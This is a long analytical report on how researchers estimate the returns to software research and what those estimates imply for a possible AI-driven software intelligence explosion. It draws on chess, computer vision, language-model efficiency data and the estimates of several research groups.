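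Even a long record may not be enough to separate the two exponents. A higher λ makes progress faster as research input grows, and a higher β makes it slower as efficiency grows. If input and efficiency always rise together, many pairs of λ and β fit the data equally well. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in American data on productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones would. Researchers can still estimate the ratio λ/β, because it is roughly the same for all the pairs that fit well.

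Better data are available for chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers have updated it frequently since 2013, and they publish how much each version gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into efficiency using Stockfish's own measurements of how much a faster computer helps, which equate 99 Elo points with a doubling of computing power. This gave them 255 usable data points on efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes, rather than by the number of people working on Stockfish.

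Progress in Stockfish came in small, irregular steps and one large jump in 2020, when the program began to judge positions with a small neural network. If a model assumes normally distributed noise, a jump that large is practically impossible, and fitting the model to it can distort the estimated exponents. Erdil and colleagues instead used a family of distributions that allows rare, large gains. In their model, a day with more research input (more tests) counts as a longer period of research, so both the expected progress and the random variation are larger.

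They then used maximum likelihood to find the parameter values that made the observed record most probable. The best fit had λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83. At these values, doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by 28%.

Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to gauge the uncertainty. The standard error for r was 0.15, which puts r = 1 at 1.2 standard errors above the estimate, a gap that chance could easily explain. The true uncertainty is larger, because the standard error doesn't include uncertainty about the model of randomness, and they report that changing this model shifts r substantially.

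Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests affected progress at all. If it didn't, λ would be zero, and a statistical test put the probability of seeing such a strong apparent effect by chance at about 0.4%. They then fitted the model with and without an effect of testing to the first 80% of the record and compared the predictions for the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model in which testing mattered. That is decent evidence, though they call the advantage slight. Causation could also run the other way, if developers test more when the program looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a statistical way to rule this out and didn't find one.

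Dividing 55% annual efficiency growth by 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives 2.4 for the same program, but this wrongly treats a temporary pace as permanent. At the fitted value of r, input growth of 23% can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving nearly three times as fast as that, helped by the jump in 2020, and the law of motion implies that such growth must slow. With the fitted exponents, the equation for ln g_A gives a growth rate that falls by about 17% a year. A few more years of data would not fix the problem, because growth settles slowly with a λ this small. Even close to the sustainable rate, the remaining gap halves only about every eight years.

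### Working from a single growth rate

Few fields keep records like Stockfish's. Most have only an average, such as "efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022". One number cannot determine three unknowns without further assumptions, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started with a very broad range of plausible values for λ and β, called a prior, and narrowed it according to how well each combination explained the observed growth.

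They did this for four fields:

- Computer vision, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved every nine months.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The amount of experience it needed halved every eleven months.
- SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Their efficiency doubled about every two years.
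- Linear programming, which finds the best solution within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery plan. Efficiency rose ninefold in twenty years, a doubling every 6.3 years.

The estimate uses the number of authors who had published on each subject as its measure of research input. The prior gave r a 90% probability of being between 0.027 and 37.5. For computer vision, updating on a single growth rate narrowed that range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44.

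Much of the narrowing comes from the assumptions. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior in which efficiency and research input typically grow together at steady rates, because they see this pattern in many fields. The medians therefore stay close to the values from division, at 1.44 against 1.45 for computer vision and 1.58 against 1.66 for reinforcement learning. The Bayesian method adds a measure of uncertainty, but with only one growth rate it can't show whether growth was slowing. There is no particular evidence that division overstated r in computer vision by as much as it did in chess, but if it did, the true value would be about 0.5.

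### The published estimates

Tadepalli lists two later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who repeated the Bayesian analysis with the number of published papers as the research input. They obtained 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

Forethought's March 2025 study, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, combines evidence from several fields into a best guess that r is about 1 to 4. It starts from the results of Erdil and colleagues and gives the most weight to computer vision. For comparison, it also considers algorithms in general, whose efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year. The American programming workforce and the number of computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year between 1970 and 2014, so Eth and Davidson divide 28 by 7 to get 4. The derivation strictly requires continuous growth rates, which give a value closer to 3.6.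 They argue that the true r for AI is probably higher than estimates from efficiency data, which omit improvements made after training and the value of more capable models. Each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (August 2025), estimates the parameter at 1.2. It starts with the vision estimate and adjusts it step by step for AI systems doing the research on fixed hardware.

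| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The result depends more on these adjustments than on the original measurement. For instance, the factor of two for capability is a judgement between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Without that factor, the same calculation would give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from a third of their estimate to three times it, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 58% probability that the parameter is above one.

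The table below lists the estimates. The range for chess is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the standard error, and Tadepalli's own range is also a 95% interval. Forethought's two ranges are judgements, and the remaining ranges are 90% intervals. A dash in the period column means that Tadepalli's list gives no dates.

| Domain | Source | Data period | Research input | Central r | Range |
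|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | from 2013 | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 2012–2022 | authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 2015–2019 | authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 1997–2018 | authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1998–2018 | authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
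| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli | — | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli | — | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software, from several fields | Forethought, March 2025 | various | various | none given | 1–4 |
| AI software, adjusted from vision | Forethought, August 2025 | 2012–2022 | authors | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI software at leading companies | Tadepalli | efficiency 2012–2025, staff from 2022 | staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

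Seven of the ten ranges include 1, and Forethought's range of 1 to 4 starts at 1. Only the ranges for SAT solvers and language models are entirely above 1, and none is entirely below it.

The SAT result is weaker than its interval suggests. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance with another paper's finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They calculated the interval as if this rough figure were exact. Epoch AI's own summary describes none of the four Bayesian results as statistically significant.

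Most of the central values exceed one, but they are not independent. Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate of Erdil and colleagues, Eth and Davidson rely on it more than on any other, and the same research on image recognition accounts for a sixth of the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency figure. An error in that record would therefore change several rows.

### Why the fields differ

Part of the spread reflects real differences in how many extra researchers each field needed. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but their r is more than twice as high because their research workforce grew far more slowly. The growth rates behind the estimates imply that the number of authors on computer vision doubled about every 13 months, while the number on SAT solvers took more than eight years to double. A field can improve quickly and still have low returns if its workforce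 grows even faster.

The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. The feedback loop depends most directly on how efficiently a finished system runs. The chess figure comes close to this, since it measures how well the program plays for a given amount of computing. The vision figure measures training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn from. Training efficiency may be a fair substitute for running efficiency. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. No such comparison is available for efficiency in using experience.

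The estimate also depends on which field researchers treat as most like AI research. Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess because its data are the best. Forethought puts the most on computer vision because modern AI relies on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, whereas SAT solvers, linear programming and the chess algorithms in question mostly don't. Both arguments are reasonable, but the central estimate for chess is below the threshold of one, while those for the more relevant fields are above it and rest on a single growth rate each. The choice of what to count as research input matters too, since tests, authors, papers and staff can grow at very different rates in the same field.

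### Returns in the wider economy

Returns to research look unusually high in software compared with the economy as a whole. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined industries, products and firms, and found that research effort rose substantially almost everywhere while output per researcher fell sharply. It estimated r at about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises productivity by only 25%. The same doubling raises efficiency by 77% at the chess estimate and by about 170% at the vision estimate.

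They use a third method, which assumes that λ is one and estimates β by measuring how far growth per researcher falls as productivity rises. Erdil and colleagues consider this approximation unreliable in general but accurate to within a few per cent on Bloom's data. Their own statistical fit gave an r of 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056, assuming that more research speeds up progress. Because researchers and productivity rose almost in parallel, the data couldn't confirm that the number of researchers had any effect on productivity. The low figure for the economy therefore depends on that assumption, which most economists would accept but these data barely support.

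The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues suggests that returns can also exceed one outside software. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Output per researcher fell steeply, but the workforce doubled only a little over four times while chip density doubled more than twenty times, so r is about 5. Forethought gives a similar figure for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, using research spending as the input and computing power per dollar as the output. It cautions that manufacturing experience and larger factories also made chips cheaper, so the true returns to research were probably lower.

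In chip research, ideas have become much harder to find while r has stayed well above one, and the same may be true of AI software.

The threshold of one also doesn't apply to a whole economy, because an economy, unlike a lab with fixed chips, can reinvest its output in more machines. Erdil and colleagues show that if those machines do the research, growth becomes explosive when r + α exceeds one, where α measures how strongly output responds to additional machines. With α at one third, a conventional value, r would need to exceed 0.67, well above the economy-wide estimates of 0.25 to 0.32. If machines could replace human labour entirely, α would approach one, and even those estimates would be high enough for explosive growth.

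## How far can the measurements behind the estimates be trusted?

Most published values of r are calculated from one growth rate for algorithmic efficiency and one for research input, so an error in either changes the result. Measurements of research input are no more reliable than those of efficiency growth, which differ more than tenfold for language models. If research input grows at 0.86 log points a year, the rate Tadepalli takes from the headcounts of leading labs, the efficiency measurements give values of r from 0.10 to 1.36.

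### Efficiency in training

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Later models usually had better methods and also bigger training runs, so the comparison needed some way to separate the two. Ho and colleagues started from a known regularity: a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training text. They then let each parameter and each word count for more in later years:

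error = a / (N · e^(u·t))^p + b / (D · e^(v·t))^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the date in years. The constants a, b, p and q describe how error falls as N and D grow, while u and v are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls at the rate u + v.

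The fit implies that this requirement halves every 8.4 months, a fall of 0.99 log points a year, which gives r = 1.15. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to r from 2.15 down to 0.68. That interval assumes the equation has the right form. The group tried about 90 variants, and pooling the ten that predicted best widened the interval to 1.5–17.6 months.

Taken at face value, the trend means that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observe a gain that large in their data. The equation also assumes that every lab has equally good methods in any given year, which is plainly false. According to an Epoch AI article by Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially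 quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoided the statistical problem by retraining old designs. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. For most components, it needed less than twice as much. All the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes the group didn't test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

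They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold in the smallest comparison, 29-fold in a larger one and about 77-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017. At 2023 budgets the extrapolated gain from all changes since 2012 is 3,360-fold. Two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 1,309-fold of this: the switch to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training text. That leaves only 2.6-fold over eleven years for everything else, or 0.09 log points a year. (An earlier version of the study had a total of 6,930-fold, but the same 2.6-fold remainder.)

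### Efficiency in running models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used market prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast running a model becomes cheaper. For each model, they multiplied the amount of text it processed on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. They then used a regression to estimate how fast the price of achieving a given score fell. To keep profit margins out of the result, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should hold prices near cost.

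The price of reaching a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, and removing that effect leaves a 3.22-fold annual decline, or 1.17 log points. The 90% interval for this decline is 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold, which corresponds to r between 0.50 and 2.22.

The choice of models matters even more than this interval suggests. The 3.22 comes only from models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all open models in the sample, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware costs fell faster than that, so the factor adjusted for hardware costs is 0.85. The restricted sample is reasonable because a lab would naturally run its AI researchers on the best-value model. But it also excludes models that were worse value than their predecessors, which makes a fall in price easier to find.

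Running costs can also fall without better ideas. A developer can use more training compute to lower them, either by training a small model for longer than usual or by training it on a larger model's output. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. Adjusting for hardware prices doesn't remove this effect, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips could lower running costs this way only a limited number of times.

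The table shows the value of r that each measurement implies when input growth is 0.86. The values in the third and fourth rows come from applying the same division to totals from the retraining study.

| Measurement | Efficiency growth, log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Retraining: only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |
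| Retraining: all gains, in very small training runs | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Retraining: all gains, at 2023 training budgets | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Price of running open models | 1.17 | 1.36 |

### Gains that grow with scale

In the retraining experiments, the part of a model's error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.093) for a Transformer and C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, where C is training compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^0.72 (0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.72). The ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

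Estimates of efficiency growth depend on which model is used as the baseline. If nobody had invented anything after the Transformer but training budgets had kept rising, each year's models would still have looked more efficient than the last when compared with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which ever larger Transformers all include one further improvement that always doubles efficiency. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all measured against ordinary Transformers of the same scale, because it is always exactly double. With input growth at 0.86, r would be 0.57 using the LSTM baseline and 0 using the Transformer baseline.

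This is a serious problem for estimates of r, because the law of motion credits all growth in efficiency to research. If larger training runs produced some of that growth, the usual division overstates what researchers achieved. Growth from that source would stop if hardware were fixed. According to Epoch AI, essentially every model of a software intelligence explosion omits this effect.

Even so, 0.10 is too low. It includes no gain from the Transformer, although people had to invent it and a lab with a large fixed stock of chips would have gained several hundredfold from adopting it. With fixed hardware, the saving would only have stopped growing. For a lab at the frontier, the 0.86 in the fourth row is therefore a more sensible estimate from the same experiments.

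That value depends heavily on a single invention. The switch to Transformers contributes 352-fold of the 3,360-fold total, and everything else combined contributes less than tenfold. A steady growth rate describes this history poorly, and the next decade's rate may depend on whether anyone, human or AI, finds another design that good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats these gains as part of a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of one's model.

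The 2023 figure is also extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the final experiments, which took three days on eight graphics chips. If the true difference between the two exponents is within 25% of the measured one, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and r anywhere from 0.65 to 1.11. The measured difference could be off because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

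Because gains from better methods depend on scale, the same idea is worth more to a lab with more computing power. At 10^16 arithmetic operations, a tiny training run by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade or so of better methods brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better hardware over ten years. If the saving from switching to Transformers grows as C^0.28, where C is training compute, a lab with twice its rival's compute gets a saving about 21% larger, and a lab with ten thousand times as much gets one about 13 times as large. The effect is therefore modest between two leading labs but very large between a leading lab and a university.

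A follower can't close this gap by copying, since it may know exactly how a method works and still gain less from it. It may also miss good ideas. A method that looks useless in a small test can help in a large run, and a lab that can afford only small tests will tend to discard it. This strengthens an input advantage but not a head start.

### Better data or better algorithms?

A model that reaches the same score with less computing power may have a better training method or better training text. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted doesn't separate the two. Epoch AI now thinks that data quality explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Over the same period,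 developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they wanted a model to do well.

Training a model on another model's output can save a lot of computing power. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% leaves out the compute that went into BERT. Imitation can greatly reduce the computing power needed for an existing level of ability, which helps a lab that wants to run more AI researchers on its chips, but it doesn't by itself give the lab a model better than the one it is copying.

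The evidence for the data explanation is also mixed. Some studies that try to exclude imitation and model-written text still find very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. But Epoch AI points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that need larger scale.

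If data matters this much, the usual measures of research input miss a large part of the effort. Labs buy data from outside companies such as Surge AI, which had annual revenue of over $1 billion. Labs' headcounts do not include the people at these companies who write and check the data. If spending on them grew faster than lab staff did, research input grew faster than the estimates assume, and r is lower than estimated.

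### The case that progress was faster than estimated

The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues, is that training efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. It covers only the main training run, not later steps such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI considers threefold too conservative. Its best guess for the whole process is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Other recent studies have central estimates between threefold and twentyfold a year. One of them finds that the first reasoning models alone brought gains on some benchmarks equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute.

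With input growth of 0.86, tenfold progress a year gives r = 2.7, and the interval around that rate of progress gives 0.8 to 4.5. Revising progress from threefold to tenfold a year should raise estimates of r by a factor of about two, less than the "several-fold" increase Epoch AI suggests. This is because r depends on the number of doublings, and tenfold growth contains 3.3 doublings, compared with 1.6 for threefold growth.

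Ho offers the tenfold figure very tentatively and isn't sure that progress was that fast before reasoning models. Benchmark scores may also exaggerate progress, because developers can tune a model to a test without improving it as much at real work. Despite the higher growth rate, Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, because so much past progress may have needed growing training budgets.

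### What counts as research input

The denominator of r has received much less scrutiny. Tadepalli's 0.86 is growth in total staff at leading labs, so a salesperson counts the same as a scientist. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority and to separate researchers from engineers. Using headcount could make the estimate of r too low or too high. If a lab hires its best people first, its effective research labour grows more slowly than its headcount and the true r is higher. AI tools that make each researcher more productive every year would have the opposite effect.

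The estimate of r depends even more on whose staff are counted. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 by 0.21 gives r = 4.4 instead of 1.07. Labs do use outside ideas. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that came to language models from computer vision. But much of the sector's work never reaches a leading lab's models, so the right value of r is probably between 1.07 and 4.4.

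Borrowed ideas raise r for the field but lower the return to any single lab's effort. Suppose a lab's own staff and the rest of the sector contribute equally, so that a 1% increase in either adds 0.5% to total research input. Total input then grows by about 0.53 a year, which gives r = 1.7. But a lab that doubles only its own research adds half a doubling to the total and gains 0.86 doublings of efficiency. A leading lab that automates its research in secret increases only its own input, so its returns could be below one even if the field's were well above one.

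Headcount also omits the computing power that labs use to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of all inputs, each weighted by its share of research spending. The justification is that a lab that keeps its costs down will shift money between staff and compute until an extra dollar on either buys the same amount of research. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage increase in research that comes from 1% more of it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending and grows by 1.3 log points a year, against 0.85 for staff, so that

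input growth = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

With this denominator, Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. The spending shares are rough guesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, but no lab publishes how much it spends on AI systems that do research.

The data also cover different periods. The staff data start in late 2022, the price data in April 2024 and the training data in 2012. If labs hired more slowly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, dividing a decade of efficiency growth by recent staff growth makes the estimate of r too low.

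Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing input growth would remove only 11%. But the calculation only varies input growth between 0.64 and 1.15, which excludes the sector-wide figure, so it probably understates how much uncertainty comes from input growth, the denominator.

### Why the historical record can't separate the causes

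Better data on efficiency, staff and compute would still leave a harder problem, because all three grew together. Suppose each doubling of staff eventually adds x doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of experimental compute adds y. If everything grows at a steady rate, then

efficiency growth = x · (staff growth) + y · (compute growth)

With the figures above, 0.92 = 0.86x + 1.3y. This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different answers satisfy it.

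| x, from staff | y, from compute | Efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

All three rows fit the past perfectly, but their predictions differ if AI systems multiply the research workforce while the chips stay fixed, because then only x matters. The loop speeds up in the top row and slows down in the middle row, and extra researchers achieve nothing in the bottom row.

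The American productivity data allowed an estimate of the ratio λ/β, but the AI software data don't determine even that. Training compute adds to the problem because it also grew, and it can raise measured efficiency without any new research. More years of the same data wouldn't help. Separating the effects of staff and compute would require cases where one grew without the other, and labs have had strong reasons to expand both at once.

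### Experiments that could separate them

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have got most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. One experiment they propose would measure how much progress comes from training data, by training models with controlled combinations of old and new algorithms and datasets. If most of the gain came from the newer datasets, they would think an explosion less likely. Epoch AI is less sure of that inference, since AI systems might build better training data themselves.

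They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Random assignment would break the historical link between staff and compute, because teams with large budgets would be no more likely to be large or talented. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well. Comparing teams with twice the people, twice the compute, or both would show what each input adds and whether extra people help much without extra compute.

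Their third proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work at larger scales. If most of them do, a lab can carry out much of its research at small scale, and a shortage of experimental compute matters less.

A trial lasting a few months would mainly measure the duplication exponent, λ, but r also depends on the difficulty exponent, β. To measure β, an experimenter could give similar teams software from different years and see which improves faster. But a team given software from 2019, for example, would already know many of the improvements discovered since, so its task would look easier than it was in 2019.

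Cost is the main obstacle to all of this. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper substitutes. Labs could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, although that would measure opinion more than output. They could also run the randomised trial with AI agents instead of human teams.

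## Does the historical figure still apply when AI systems do the research?

Even a perfect measurement of past returns would describe human researchers whose employers bought more chips every year, not AI systems working with a fixed number of chips. Most of the measurements also cover the cost of training a model rather than how much research the finished model can do.

In Forethought's August 2025 study, Davidson and Houlden correct for these differences, which lowers r from 1.4 to 1.2. The change is small only because the upward corrections, which together multiply r by 2.9, happen to roughly cancel the downward ones, which multiply it by 0.3.

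| Change | Multiplies r by | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|
| Better training makes models more capable | 2 | small machine-learning experiments, studies of human productivity |
| Developers improve models after training | 1.45 | judgement |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 0.75 | judgement |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 0.56 | two measurements of progress in image recognition |
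| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 0.7 | an assumed steady fall in r |

### Cheaper copies or better researchers

If a lab finds a training method that needs half the computing power, it can either train the same model with half as much or train a better model with the same amount as before. This choice makes a large difference to r.

If the lab keeps performance the same, running costs fall too, but perhaps by less than training costs. Labs get the most from a training budget by increasing parameters and training text together, so a lab that can match an old model with a quarter of the compute would use half as many parameters and half as much text. The new model costs half as much to run, so two doublings of training efficiency bring only one doubling of running efficiency. Davidson and Houlden treat this as the low estimate of running efficiency gains and equal gains as the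 high estimate, and cut r from 1.4 to about 1 when they count efficiency alone. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 because developers have other ways to make a finished model cheaper to run, such as storing its numbers less precisely or sending easy tasks to a smaller model.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that if the lab instead trains a smarter model, the same halving of training cost is worth about two doublings of research labour. On their figures, a smarter model therefore provides two to four times as many doublings as cheaper copies of the old one. The final r would be almost exactly one with their lowest value, 1.7 doublings, and about 1.5 with their highest, 2.5.

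Labs seem to value greater capability more than lower cost. Forethought's March 2025 study, by Eth and Davidson, contrasts GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper version of an existing OpenAI model, with GPT-4, which was more capable. Developers were much more excited by GPT-4. This is weak evidence about research, though, because a model can be far more useful to customers without being that much better at improving AI.

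The correction for work done after training has a similar problem, and Davidson and Houlden's factor of 1.45 is a guess. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques, such as better prompting or giving a model tools, often improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. But these gains were in particular domains, and Davidson and Houlden warn that such techniques may soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

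Estimates of r depend heavily on the value of smarter models, as Davidson's debate with Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows. Greenblatt had assumed that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency supplies about one doubling of research labour, while Davidson argued for about two. Greenblatt's figures for annual growth were 3.5-fold for efficiency and 1.6-fold for research labour. Adjusted for the computing power that labs also added, these figures imply an r of 0.9 under Greenblatt's original assumption and 1.8 under Davidson's. Greenblatt largely accepted the argument and raised the probability that a software intelligence explosion is feasible from roughly 50% to 60%. The increase was small partly because Davidson had also persuaded Greenblatt that r will fall as software approaches its limits.

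### Fixed hardware

The downward corrections come mainly from holding hardware constant, which leads Eth and Davidson to halve their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. With fixed hardware, labs could no longer increase the number of experiments they run each year, a constraint with its own literature. They would also lose a source of new methods. In the past, each time labs could afford much larger training runs, researchers could look for methods that work only at that size, and nobody had yet found the easy ones.

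Davidson and Houlden estimate this second effect from two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured progress towards one fixed level of performance, which excludes methods that help only at larger scales, and found that efficiency doubled every sixteen months. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16.

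This is a reasonable idea, but the number is uncertain. The two studies cover different years and use different methods, so scale may not explain the whole gap between them. The correction also reduces all of r, including the gains from prompting and tools, which probably depend much less on hardware size. On the other hand, the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scale matters even more for language models.

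### Duplicated effort

When a lab runs a million AI researchers, many will pursue the same idea. Human researchers also duplicated each other's work, and the historical figure for r already includes this effect through the duplication exponent, λ. It therefore needs a further correction only if AI researchers duplicate work more or less than people did.

AI systems may well duplicate more work than human researchers do. Davidson once gave 0.4 as a median for λ and mentioned possible evidence for 0.2. Greenblatt objected that, at 0.4, a thousand average OpenAI researchers would achieve no more than one working at sixteen times normal speed, because 1,000^0.4 is about 16. At 0.2, that one researcher would need to be only four times as fast. Greenblatt found both implausible, but thought it fairly reasonable that a thousand researchers might only match a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which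 also follows from 0.4. Greenblatt's own median was about 0.55 for changes of the size labs are likely to face.

If Greenblatt is right, λ isn't constant, because the first few colleagues help a lot and later ones help less. A lab that went from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions would then gain little from each extra worker, and the historical r would be too high.

Greenblatt also suspected that he and Davidson were using λ for different things, with Davidson's version including the shortage of computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden later separated the two, setting λ at 0.6 and multiplying it by 0.5, the share of progress they attribute to research labour rather than experiments. The product, 0.3, means that a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers makes progress about eight times as fast.

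A low λ can also make an explosion more likely. An AI researcher that thinks twice as fast does twice the work without duplicating anyone else's, so doubling speed doubles the effective research input, while doubling the number of copies multiplies it by only 2^λ. In the law of motion, the returns to speed are 1/β, which equals r/λ. If the historical estimate of r is 1.2, the returns to speed are 2 when λ is 0.6 and 3 when λ is 0.4.

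How much this matters depends on how much of each software improvement goes into running copies faster rather than running more of them. Greenblatt roughly estimates that speed rises with the cube root of the factor by which running costs fall. Halving the cost would then let a lab run 1.59 times as many copies, each 1.26 times as fast. Compared with running twice as many copies at the old speed, that raises r by about 14% if λ is 0.7 and by 50% if λ is 0.4.

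### Can ordinary researchers replace a much better one?

All of these corrections treat a better model as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could match Alec Radford at AI research. This problem also arises with abilities beyond those of any person. Someone who could read and understand the entire internet would connect facts that nobody had connected before, and might find easy discoveries where everybody else saw only hard ones. We could predict little about that person's first year of work from how quickly ideas became harder for human researchers to find. The same could be true of each new generation of AI systems that surpass people.

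Davidson accepts that no number of average researchers may equal a genius, but argues that the estimate requires only the value of a small improvement in researcher quality. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation more productive than average is worth three average ones, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation brings the same gain, an improvement of six standard deviations makes progress about eleven times as fast. The model records this as 729 parallel researchers, although 729 real ones would probably achieve less. The model falsely assumes both that quality can be converted into numbers and that extra researchers keep helping without limit, but these two errors are meant to cancel out.

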